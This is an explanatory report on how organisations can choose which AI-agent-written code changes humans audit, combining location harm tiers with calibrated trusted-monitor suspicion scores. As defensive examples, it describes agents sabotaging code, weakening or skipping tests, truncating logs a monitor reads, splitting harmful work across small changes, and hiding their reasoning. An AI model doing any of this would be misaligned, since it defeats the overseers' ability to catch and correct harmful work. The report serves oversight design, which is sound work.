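# Choosing which AI-written code changes humans audit: combining where a change lands with how suspicious a trusted monitor finds it

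## Why AI-written changes need a review queue

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a code base before it takes effect. AI agents, which take a task in plain language and then write, run and submit code on their own, now produce changes faster than people can read them. An organisation in that position has to decide which changes a person will read closely and which will go in without a close reading. One way to decide is a review queue, which ranks the incoming changes so that people can work down from the top until their time runs out.

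A *change* is one proposed edit that a team reviews and merges as a unit. Many developers call it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. An *audit* is a person's careful reading of one change to decide whether it is harmful. The *audit budget* is the number of audits, or hours of auditing, available in a period.

### From proposal to merge

An author, human or machine, edits a copy of the code and submits the change. At Meta, the author also describes the change and how it will be tested, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Either the author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the next steps, which are much the same across the industry. Reviewers read the altered lines and comment on them, the author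 revises, and this repeats until the reviewers accept or reject the change or the author drops it. Accepted changes are merged into the shared code that everyone else builds on. Automated tests usually run before release. Meta then releases new code in stages, while engineers watch the logs and stand ready to undo it.

Code review finds defects, spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and lets senior staff teach junior staff. An audit is narrower because the auditor only has to judge whether the change would do harm and can ignore whether its design is elegant.

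Long before AI agents arrived, reviewers decided how closely to read a change mostly by looking at who had written it. They read changes from experienced colleagues with good records lightly and changes from newcomers thoroughly. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company in 2026. Several interviewees said this habit breaks down when nobody can tell how much of a change its nominal author wrote or even read. One said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors had become more likely to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less likely. Written descriptions had improved over the same period, with 47% of respondents saying that descriptions lacked needed context less often and 20% saying more often. A reviewer may therefore now get a well-written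 description of a change from someone who does not understand it.

### Volume against reading time

An early sign that agents can greatly increase the number of code changes to review came from open-source software. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), using data collected up to June 2025, describes a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with agents in three days, after submitting 176 without them in the previous three years.

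At Meta, lines of code per change landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If both figures cover the same body of work, each developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

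According to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, points out that merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. Both cautions are about how much useful work got done. Reviewers have to read code whether or not it was worth writing, so the amount of code is a better measure of their workload than of productivity, although padded code is faster to read than dense code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there.

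*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled. Total volume had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had reached only 1.5 times its level then. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

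The company kept pace with the surge in pull requests by letting more of them skip human review. Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests before the surge and 68% at the end of it, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was cursory. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Careful review did not get faster either. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

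It is hard to tell whether this did damage. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one declined slightly, and authors did not have to fix their AI-written work unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

Reviewers in a far larger sample responded differently, by reading more carefully. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who studied 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%, with no significant change in bug reports. Woodruff suspects that these firms are more disciplined than most, because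 the data comes from companies that pay for engineering analytics. The size of the increase may also matter, since a team can handle a third more changes by reviewing more slowly, but probably not three times as many. Hiring offers limited relief in either case, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new recruits do not know it yet.

Handing review to AI has not removed the difficulty either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, while 22% said it had become easier. Those who used AI for reviewing reported no less trouble than the rest, though overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the survey cannot show that the tools don't help. Only 13% of those asked how they used AI in review said they used it to prioritise pull requests. He and colleagues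 advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go in without a human review, and to keep track of which code people no longer read. In a company that does neither, some changes still go unread, but which ones depends on deadlines and how tired the reviewers are.

### Mistakes and deliberate harm

A harmful change can be an accident. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way almost everyone views their mail. The change looked good, and the team noticed the flaw only after merging it.

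A harmful change can also be deliberate, in which case its author has a reason to make it look ordinary. An AI agent might write one because an outsider has planted instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection), or because training has left the model with aims its operators did not intend. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, lists malicious changes from a compromised agent in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* as a threat separate from ordinary vulnerabilities, which now arrive in greater numbers, and describes treating agents as a new type of insider threat.

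Nearly all the measurements concern accidents. Adams and colleagues counted reverts and production incidents (failures in the live service), and He and colleagues counted reverts and follow-up fixes. Anthropic also looked at mistakes when it estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Researchers can count these events because someone noticed that something had gone wrong.

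The results may not carry over to deliberate harm. A model trained on past incidents learns what accidents look like, and a saboteur has no reason to write changes that resemble them. Sabotage is also likely to be much rarer than accidents, and successful sabotage may never lead to a revert or an incident report. The catch rate for accidental defects is a reasonable first guess at the catch rate for sabotage, but an organisation that cares about sabotage has to test for it directly.

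### What location and suspicion each leave out

If reviewers can no longer use the author's reputation to decide how closely to read a change, they need other signals. One is *location sensitivity*, which is how much harm a bad change could do because of the code it touches or affects. Another is a *suspicion score*, a monitoring model's estimate of how likely the change is to be harmful. The score should come from a *trusted monitor*, a model that its operators are confident is not working against them and that is usually weaker than the model writing the code.

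If one change edits the code that checks users' passwords and another edits the colours of an internal dashboard, ranking them by location puts the password change far ahead before anyone has read either. But most edits to password code are routine upkeep, and a malicious edit to the same lines would get the same rating. Adams and colleagues make this point about fixed checks on file paths and other metadata, which cannot determine what a change does.

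The suspicion score has the opposite gap because it leaves out the stakes. If the monitor gives both changes a score of 0.3, an auditor with time for only one should review the password change, but the scores don't show that. Operators could ask the monitor to include the stakes in its score, but then an auditor couldn't tell whether suspicion or high stakes had raised it.

Each signal can also be wrong. The location rating will be too low if a harmless-looking file feeds data to a critical one. The monitor is the weaker model, so it may not understand what some code does. Meta and Anthropic both already use a change's location and contents to decide how much human attention it gets.

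### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Any score becomes a flag once someone picks a cut-off and sends everything above it to a person. Four quantities describe how well a flag works:

- The *base rate* is the share of all changes that are harmful before anyone looks at a signal.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful changes that the flag picks out.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless changes that it flags.
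- *Precision* is the share of flagged changes that are in fact harmful.

People often confuse recall with precision, and when harm is rare the two can lie very far apart.

Meta's Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. These numbers are realistic for a worked case, although the model predicts accidents and so doesn't produce a suspicion score in the sense used here. Suppose 10,000 changes arrive and 10 of them are harmful, a rate chosen only for illustration.

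| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 994 | 8,996 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-positive rate is 994 out of 9,990, just under 10%. Precision is 6 out of 1,000, or 0.6%, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged changes are harmless. The same result follows from a short formula:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ share of changes flagged = 0.6 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.006

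The flag is still worth having, because an auditor would read about 167 flagged changes for each harmful one, compared with 1,000 when picking at random. But harmful changes are so rare that even if the flag had the same recall and a false-positive rate of only 1%, about 94 of every 100 flagged changes would be harmless. If the harm is sabotage and the base rate is one in 100,000, an auditor using the original flag would read roughly 16,700 flagged changes for each harmful one.

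When precision is low, auditors who find nothing week after week are likely to read less carefully. A team that can audit 200 of the 10,000 changes also has time for only a fifth of the thousand flagged ones. If it picks those 200 at random from the flagged set, it should expect to find one harmful change, occasionally two. Auditing the highest-scoring changes first should improve on that, provided the score still separates harmful changes from harmless ones near the top of its range. The team also needs to rate locations so that auditors review changes to the password code before changes to the dashboard.

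## Rating code locations by the harm a bad change could do

A team that lists its sensitive code from memory will remember the password check. It may forget the script that deletes old logs, because nobody thinks of that script as dangerous until they need the logs. Working backwards from possible losses catches more of this code. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the losses that the organisation cannot accept.
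2. Find the code that guards against each loss or could cause it.
3. Group that code into *tiers*, so that all the code in one tier has roughly the same sensitivity.
4. Give each tier a *harm weight*, a number for how bad a harmful change there is relative to one in another tier.
5. Name a person who owns the ratings.
6. Set a date for revising them.

### From losses to code

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI company whose coding agents work on the company's own code. It starts with six possible losses, including the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the code base. It then identifies conditions that could lead to those losses and turns each condition into a rule that the system must keep. For example, one condition is that the safeguards no longer match what the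 model can do, so the rule is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. A team rating its code can then ask which files each rule depends on. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would plausibly reach different results from the same material, so it is worth having two people do this separately and compare their lists.

At an AI company, much of the code that comes out of this exercise will be oversight code, security code or training code.

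Oversight code lets people see what AI systems are doing and stop them. It includes logging, monitors, the graders that score models in evaluations, and the review queue itself. A bad change here may do no immediate damage. If an edit drops one kind of event from the agents' logs, the product still works and the tests still pass. The harm comes later, when something else goes wrong and nobody notices. Ordinary tests deserve some protection for the same reason. GitHub advises reviewers of AI-generated code to watch for tests that have been deleted or skipped instead of fixed.

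Security code handles authentication (checking who someone is), permissions (what they are allowed to do), and secrets such as passwords and keys. A bad change could let an outsider in, or give an agent access to systems its operators meant to keep it out of.

Training code shapes the next model. Reward functions score a model's behaviour during training, and data filters determine which data it learns from. Reverting a bad change to either does not repair a model already trained with it. A company that trains no models can ignore this category, but it probably has other sensitive code, such as the code that moves customers' money.

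### Tiers, weights and an owner

Three or four tiers are probably enough, since few teams could justify finer distinctions. A change that touches several files gets the highest tier among them. Code that nobody has rated should start in a middle tier, because the team doesn't yet know how much harm a bad change there could do.

To set the weights, a team can fix the bottom tier at 1 and ask people who know the systems how many harmful changes in that tier would be as bad as one in the tier they are rating. Suppose three engineers, asked separately about the top tier, answer 30, 100 and 300. The ordinary average is 143, which mostly reflects the largest answer. The geometric mean (the cube root of 30 × 100 × 300) is about 97, and it treats an answer three times too high as the same size of error as one three times too low. The team might settle on 100 for the top tier and 10 for the middle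 one. Because these figures are rough, it should also try 30 and 300 for the top tier. If the same changes come out at the top of the queue each time, the team doesn't need to agree on an exact weight.

Engineers rating a location should assume that a change there is harmful and judge only how bad the result would be. If they also allow for how likely a harmful change is, the queue will count likelihood twice, once in the weight and again in the suspicion score. The weight of oversight code depends on which other safeguards cover the same problems. Disabling a monitor that guards against data leaks is nearly as bad as causing a leak if nothing else would catch the leak, but it matters much less if two other checks would.

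Ratings also need an owner, which is easy to overlook. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents describe controls such as access limits and sandboxes but don't specify who writes the policy each control enforces, though they add that companies may have such people without naming them publicly. The owner should preferably be someone whose own work doesn't wait in the audit queue, since a lower rating means a faster merge. Revising the ratings every quarter is a reasonable starting point, with an extra revision after any serious incident or large reorganisation of the code.

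### Path lists and GitHub's reviewer rules

The simplest way to record ratings is a path list, which assigns a tier to each folder or file pattern. People can read it easily, and a program can apply it to every change with almost no computation. Many teams already keep a similar list in an ownership file. On GitHub this file is called CODEOWNERS, and each line pairs a file pattern with the people or teams responsible for the matching files. GitHub requests a review from those owners when a change touches their files, and an administrator can make their approval required.

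Ownership is a poor substitute for sensitivity, because even low-risk code, such as a dashboard's colour settings, can have an owner. The ownership file format also has pitfalls, which GitHub's *About code owners* describes. When several patterns match a file, the last one takes precedence, so a broad pattern near the bottom can override a careful one above it. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team does not exist or lacks write access. If a line names several owners, any one of them can give the required approval. The ownership file needs an owner too, although a change can't choose its own reviewers by editing the file, because GitHub uses the version on the branch that the change would merge into.

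GitHub's newer required reviewer rule comes closer to a list of tiers. GitHub previewed it in November 2025 and fully released it the following February (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). An administrator can name up to 15 teams, give each one a set of file patterns, and require between 0 and 10 approvals from each (GitHub, *Available rules for rulesets*). If an administrator requires zero approvals, GitHub adds the team to the change for information only. GitHub gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for every change to authentication files.

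Both features allow exclusions. In CODEOWNERS, a team can exempt a subfolder by listing it on a later line with no owner. In the newer rule, a pattern that starts with an exclamation mark removes files that earlier patterns matched, which can exempt the documentation inside a sensitive folder. An exclusion that is too broad also removes protection from files that need it. Administrators can let chosen roles, teams and apps bypass the rules, so someone should check that list whenever the team reviews the ratings.

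A required review blocks the merge until someone approves, which suits a small top tier, but it doesn't rank the changes. A team whose patterns match 2,000 changes a month has to review all of them, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers already approved about half of pull requests without comment. For lower tiers, the patterns are more useful as an input to ranking the queue.

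### Following dependencies

Path lists and GitHub's rules depend only on which files a change edits, so they miss harm that reaches other files through shared code. Suppose a company's monitor reads the logs of its coding agents, and loads each log using a function that shortens long text, from a library shared across the company. An agent working on a slow web page lowers the function's default limit from 200,000 characters to 20,000. The page gets faster, and every test passes because the test logs are short. But the monitor uses the default limit, so it now reads only the first tenth of a 200,000-character log.

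| File | What it does | Tier by path list | Tier by dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor/score | Scores the agents' work | Top | Top |
| monitor/read_logs | Loads logs for the monitor | Top | Top |
| shared/text (the edited file) | Shortens text for many programs | Bottom | Top |
| dashboard/colours | Sets the dashboard's colours | Bottom | Bottom |

The edit gets a weight of 1 if it is rated by path alone, because it changes one line in a bottom-tier file. A dependency graph, which records which files use which others, can correct this rating. A program uses the graph to find every file that depends on shared/text, directly or through other files, and gives the edit the highest tier it finds. Here, monitor/read_logs uses shared/text, and monitor/score uses monitor/read_logs, so the edit gets the top tier's weight of 100.

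Because so much code depends on shared libraries, the correction can fill the top tier with harmless maintenance if it counts every edit to a popular library. One way to limit this is to build the graph from functions, so that an edit counts only if it alters a function that the monitor calls. Another is to give the monitor its own copy of the library, pinned to one version. Edits to the shared library then reach the monitor only when someone changes the file that sets the version, and that file can go in the top tier. However, the monitor also doesn't get bug fixes until someone updates the version.

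A graph built from the code alone also misses some links. It may not show that a build file determines which version of a library goes into the monitor, or that the monitor reads a setting from a separate file when it starts. The build system's records can supply some of these links, and the team has to add the rest by hand. Meanwhile, the team can put build files in a high tier based on their paths. The example in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) similarly requires two approvals for changes to workflow files, which define what GitHub runs automatically.

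### Whether the damage can be undone

Two changes can affect equally large parts of a system but differ in how easily people can repair the damage. Hartwig Grabowski's *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a proposed design for AI-assisted development, sets the level of human control by both reach and reversibility. Before merging, a person must approve any change that breaks an interface other programs rely on or alters a basic rule of the system. An agent may make additions to an interface, which a person reviews afterwards. Changes to the internal workings of one component need no human involvement.

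Some companies use simpler signals. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes how Tealium labels any pull request that changes a database schema, the structure in which a database stores its records. If such a change deletes records, restoring the old schema may not bring them back.

Letting internal changes through automatically is risky for the same reason. An engineer can revert a local edit to a monitor's internals in a minute, but nobody can then stop what the monitor missed in the meantime. Reverting an edit also doesn't recover a leaked key. For rating purposes, a change is reversible only if people would notice the harm in time and could undo the change's effects as well as its code.

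### Predicting where vulnerabilities are

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested how well 28 measurements of a file predicted whether it contained security vulnerabilities, using the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel. Models combining these measurements found over 80% of the files with known vulnerabilities while flagging fewer than 25% of the others. A file's history, such as how often it had changed and how many developers had worked on it, predicted vulnerabilities better than the complexity of its code.

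Fewer than 1.4% of the files had a known vulnerability, though, so precision was under 5%. For one Firefox release, the model selected 2,640 of about 11,000 files. Shin and colleagues estimated that a security engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them at one day per file. The selected files also tended to be long, so compared with choosing files at random, the models cut the number of files to read by over 71% but the number of lines by just over 28%.

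Crash reports offer another way to narrow the search. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) collected the code that was running when Windows 8 crashed, reasoning that outsiders can exploit only code that their input reaches. This picked out 48.4% of the system's binaries (compiled program files), which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. The method is better at ruling code out than at ranking what remains, because nearly half the binaries are still on the list. It would also be a poor guide to where AI agents inside a company could do harm, since an agent can edit a reward function that no outside user's input reaches.

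Methods for predicting which individual changes introduce vulnerabilities do much worse on realistic data. Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, compared eight methods on over a million commits (recorded edits) from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, on which a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets roughly the base rate. On Linux, the methods averaged 0.805 when tested, as in earlier work, only on commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability. The average fell to 0.016 when ordinary commits were included. That realistic test had about one vulnerable commit for every 217 safe ones, so a random ranking would score about 0.005, and JIT-Fine, the best method in the easier test, scored the same.

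Recent research is less directly useful for rating files. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a survey of vulnerability detectors that need few labelled examples, lists 28 studies that work only on functions and one that works only on files. Language models can at least draft a list of sensitive locations. Before the bug search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined constants might get a 1, and one that handled user authentication might get a 5. The system in *Antaeus* (2026) first uses keywords to discard functions unlikely to involve access control, configuration or other sensitive operations, then has a model rank the rest.

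Lessons from past vulnerabilities help a little. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), guidance based on the causes of earlier vulnerabilities helped a model find the right file in about 6 more cases out of 108. The broader gains did not extend to projects with over 5,000 source files, where people most need help deciding where to look.

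Models' judgements of severity need checking too. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that severity ratings were wrong for 14 of 27 bugs the model had found, and too high for 13 of those 14. Severity depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker already has, which are hard to see in the source code. Later models may judge it better, especially if they get that information. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies and recommends using language models to gather evidence for analysts, but not leaving the ranking to the models. None of the studies had tested whether human analysts could use the models' explanations.

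A tier reflects how much harm a bad change could do, while even a perfect predictor of vulnerabilities would show only where accidental flaws are likely. A file of constants is unlikely to contain a bug, but if one of those constants is the score at which a monitor alerts a person, the file belongs in the top tier. Past incidents and vulnerabilities are more useful for checking the ratings than for setting them. For example, if serious incidents keep starting in bottom-tier code, the tiers are wrong.

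### Where agents make security-related changes

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding agents work on security and how people respond. They took 33,596 pull requests by five agents from a dataset compiled by Li and colleagues and searched the titles and descriptions for security terms. They checked the 2,598 matches by hand and confirmed 1,293 as security-related, or 3.85% of all the pull requests, from 520 project repositories. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) counted only 675 in a collection of similar size, so the figure depends heavily on how "security-related" is defined. They also found that the changes they counted sometimes introduced new weaknesses, such as injection flaws, which let an attacker pass off commands as data.

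Siddiq and colleagues recorded the kind of project and work, but not which file paths the agents edited. Nearly half of the security-related pull requests (606) were in web projects. Of all the security-related pull requests, 495 involved configuration, 377 authentication and permissions, 367 dependencies, and 262 logging and monitoring, with many counted in several categories. Agents often added or extended authentication as part of an ordinary feature without presenting it as a security change. A search of titles and descriptions can miss such a change, but a path list would catch it if the authentication code was in a listed folder.

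The median security-related pull request took 3.92 hours to close, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest. These times include waiting, and much of the 36-fold gap comes from other differences between the two groups. OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the pull requests in the dataset but relatively few of the security-related ones, and people closed its work within minutes either way. Within each agent's work, the security-related median was 1.2 to 3.5 times the median for the rest. Among pull requests with long descriptions, the median was 16.5 hours for security-related ones and 5.7 hours for the rest, while those with short or medium descriptions closed within minutes whether or not they concerned security.

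The reviewers in this sample therefore spent some extra time on security changes, but mainly when the change was large. A one-line edit like the one in the shared text library would probably have passed review in minutes. Changes to security settings and access rules also closed quickly, with a median of 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. The data ends in 2025 and covers popular open-source projects, so reviewers inside companies may behave differently today.

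### Signs that the ratings have gone wrong

Ratings go stale as the code changes. When someone renames a folder, the old pattern matches nothing and the files fall into the default tier for unlisted code. A program can check every night for patterns that match no files, owners who have left, new folders that no pattern covers, and a growing share of changes in the default tier. It can also get a list of errors in an ownership file from GitHub, but that list omits patterns with valid syntax that point to the wrong place, so the team has to check the matches as well.

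A top tier can also grow too large to audit, as with the 2,640 Firefox files. It is too large when top-tier changes regularly outnumber the audits available. If 800 of a month's 10,000 changes are top-tier and the team can audit only 200, it needs another way to pick which 200 to read. The team can use the suspicion score, but it should also check whether all 800 could do comparable harm. Tiers tend to grow because nobody gets blamed for rating code too high. A team can counter this by requiring a written reason for each addition and reconsidering the oldest entries at every revision.

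Ratings can fail even when every file is in the right tier, because one task may be split into several changes. For example, one change adds an unused option, another alters a default, and a third connects the two. Each may look minor and sit in a low tier, but together they change how a sensitive component behaves. Carlucci and colleagues describe this as a general problem with code review, which judges individual changes and not their cumulative effect.

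Splitting work into smaller changes is usually innocent, so it is weak evidence of bad intent. Reviewers prefer small changes, and at Tealium an author can clear the label for an oversized pull request by dividing it. A more useful warning sign is a series of low-rated changes from the same task that affect the same sensitive component in the dependency graph. If every change is tagged with the task that produced it, a program can combine these changes, rate them as one, and send them all to a single auditor. The combined set should include changes that have already merged, since the last change may arrive weeks after the first.

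## Getting a usable suspicion score from a trusted monitor

When people can't audit every top-tier change, they have to use the suspicion score to choose which ones to read. To get a score, a team shows each change to a monitor, asks a fixed question about it, and converts the answer into a probability of harm.

### What the monitor reads

The input that takes the least compute to process is the lines added and removed, plus some of the code around them. With this, a monitor can detect a deleted test or a password written into the code. It would probably pass the shared text library edit that truncated the logs, because lowering a default limit looks like ordinary tuning. To detect the problem, the monitor also needs a description of the agent's task and a list of the other programs that rely on the default.

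A monitor that sees the task and the change's description can compare the code with them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a Claude model that reads proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. A bug is weak evidence of bad intent because honest authors often write bugs, but an unrequested effect that the description omits is stronger evidence.

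The monitor can also be given the record of the agent's session: the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results it saw. If the agent edited a test, this record will often show whether the old test was wrong or the agent couldn't get its code to pass, which isn't clear from the edit alone. OpenAI gives its monitor everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself while working out what to do.

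An agent's reasoning helps the monitor only if it reflects what the agent is really doing. A company that rewards or penalises a model for the content of its reasoning may teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. A team that buys its agents from a vendor usually can't check whether this happened, so it should treat innocent reasoning as only weak evidence that a change is safe, though alarming reasoning is still strong evidence of harm.

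The agent under suspicion also produces much of the full record, and a plausible explanation from it can lower the suspicion score below what the code deserves. To guard against this, the monitor can score each change twice, first on the code and task alone and then on the full record. If the second score is much lower, the auditor should see both.

The monitor needs to know which programs use the edited function, but the team should not tell it the change's tier, because location would then count twice in the queue.

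### Asking for a score

It helps to ask the monitor first whether the change does anything the task didn't call for, whether its description leaves out an effect, and whether it weakens a test, a log or a permission check. The monitor then scores the change from 0 to 10, using written descriptions of several points on the scale. A 2 might mean "unusual, but the task explains it", and an 8 "has an effect that neither the task nor the description explains". These scores are more useful for a queue than answers to "Is this change harmful?", which sort changes into only two groups. If the monitor writes its reasons before the score, the auditor also gets a place to start reading.

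Anthropic and OpenAI mostly score agents' sessions, while a review queue needs a score for each change. A session may produce several changes and a change may take several sessions, so a program can use the task tags on changes to find the relevant sessions and take the highest score among them. Long sessions then look more suspicious than they should, because they have more steps that the monitor could wrongly flag. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in 1,000 has an 18% chance of flagging at least one step in a harmless session of 200 steps (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Having the monitor read the whole session and give it one score avoids most of this, if the session fits in the monitor's context window.

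### Turning scores into probabilities

*Calibration* converts the monitor's raw scores into probabilities that match how often changes with that score turn out to be harmful. It is needed because a raw score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. Calibration requires changes labelled as harmful or harmless. Ordinary merged changes can serve as the harmless examples, since nearly all of them are harmless. The harmful examples have to come from past incidents and from changes that testers write for the purpose.

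Suppose a team has 200 harmful changes and 2,000 harmless ones, and runs the monitor on all of them:

| Score | Harmful changes | Harmless changes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 80 (40%) | 10 (0.5%) | 80 | 7.4% |
| 6–8 | 60 (30%) | 90 (4.5%) | 6.7 | 0.66% |
| 3–5 | 40 (20%) | 300 (15%) | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| 0–2 | 20 (10%) | 1,600 (80%) | 0.125 | 0.013% |

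The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a score occurs among harmful changes than among harmless ones. In the top band it is 40% ÷ 0.5% = 80. To get a probability, the team combines it with the base rate, written as odds:

odds of harm = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

probability of harm = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 999. For the top band, the odds of harm are 80 ÷ 999, or about 0.080, and the probability is 0.080 ÷ 1.080, or 7.4%.

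A team that counted within its labelled set would get a very different answer, 89%, because 80 of the 90 changes in the top band are harmful. The figure is high only because the team put one harmful change in the set for every ten harmless ones. If the true base rate were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be 0.08%. The likelihood ratio is 80 whatever the base rate, so it is the number to store, and the team can apply a new base rate whenever its estimate changes.

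The top band matters most but rests on the fewest cases. Another sample of 2,000 harmless changes could easily put 5 or 18 in that band instead of 10, which would make the likelihood ratio 160 or 44. Some changes labelled harmless may also be harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about two of the 2,000 would be, and a good monitor would tend to put them in the top band, so someone should read those ten changes before anyone relies on the ratio. If a band contains no harmless changes, the ratio becomes infinite. Adding a half to every count prevents this.

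Bands are easy to explain, but they treat a 6 and an 8 alike. A logistic curve assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the score. It has only two parameters to fit, so it works with few labelled cases if that assumption is roughly right. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, but it needs more labelled cases and often gives several neighbouring scores the same probability.

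Auditors' verdicts can add to the labelled set, but they are not always right. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If a team records every dismissed flag as "harmless", it calibrates its monitor to its reviewers' mistakes. A second person could check a sample of the dismissals. The team also has to recalibrate when it changes the monitor, the wording of the question or the agent that writes the code, since any of these can shift the scores.

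Calibration matters when the team combines a monitor's scores with harm weights or with a second monitor's scores, because the gaps between raw scores have no fixed meaning. In the table, a change that scores 8 is about five times as likely to be harmful as one that scores 4, not twice as likely. If the team ranked changes by one monitor's scores alone, calibration wouldn't change the order of the queue.

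### Ties at the cut-off

Suppose 10,000 changes arrive, the team can audit 200, and the monitor gives 30 changes a 10, 60 a 9 and 400 an 8. A cut-off at 9 would produce 90 audits and leave 110 unused, while a cut-off at 8 would require 490. To use its full budget, the team has to choose 110 of the 400 changes that scored 8 some other way. If it chooses at random, each has a 27.5% chance of an audit, so if four harmful changes scored 8, the team should expect to find about one of them. The problem gets worse as the budget shrinks, and a team with 20 audits couldn't cover all 30 changes that scored 10.

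Averaging several readings on the 0-to-10 scale works better than asking for a score from 0 to 100, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Five readings allow 51 different averages, and the team needs the extra readings only for the tied group. Reading each of the 400 tied changes four more times takes 1,600 readings, compared with 40,000 for the whole month's changes.

Some models also return the probability they gave each possible score. If a monitor put 60% on 8, 30% on 9 and 10% on 7, the team can compute a weighted average of 8.2 after running the monitor once. If the vendor doesn't provide those probabilities, the team can show the monitor two tied changes at a time and ask which is more suspicious.

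The extra digits may still be noise. The team can check whether, among labelled changes that all scored 8, the finer score ranks harmful changes above harmless ones clearly more than half the time. If it doesn't, the team should break ties by location instead.

### A weaker monitor or the strongest one

A weaker monitor is easier to trust. People have had longer to study an older model, and a model that struggles with long plans is unlikely to be carrying out a hidden one. In February, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to monitor agents that mostly ran on its successor, Opus 4.6.

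A weaker monitor misses more, and the gap between it and the model it monitors can grow without anyone deciding that it should. By August, Anthropic's monitors were Opus 4.6 and 4.8, while its strongest internal model was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, was alone as big an advance as several ordinary releases.

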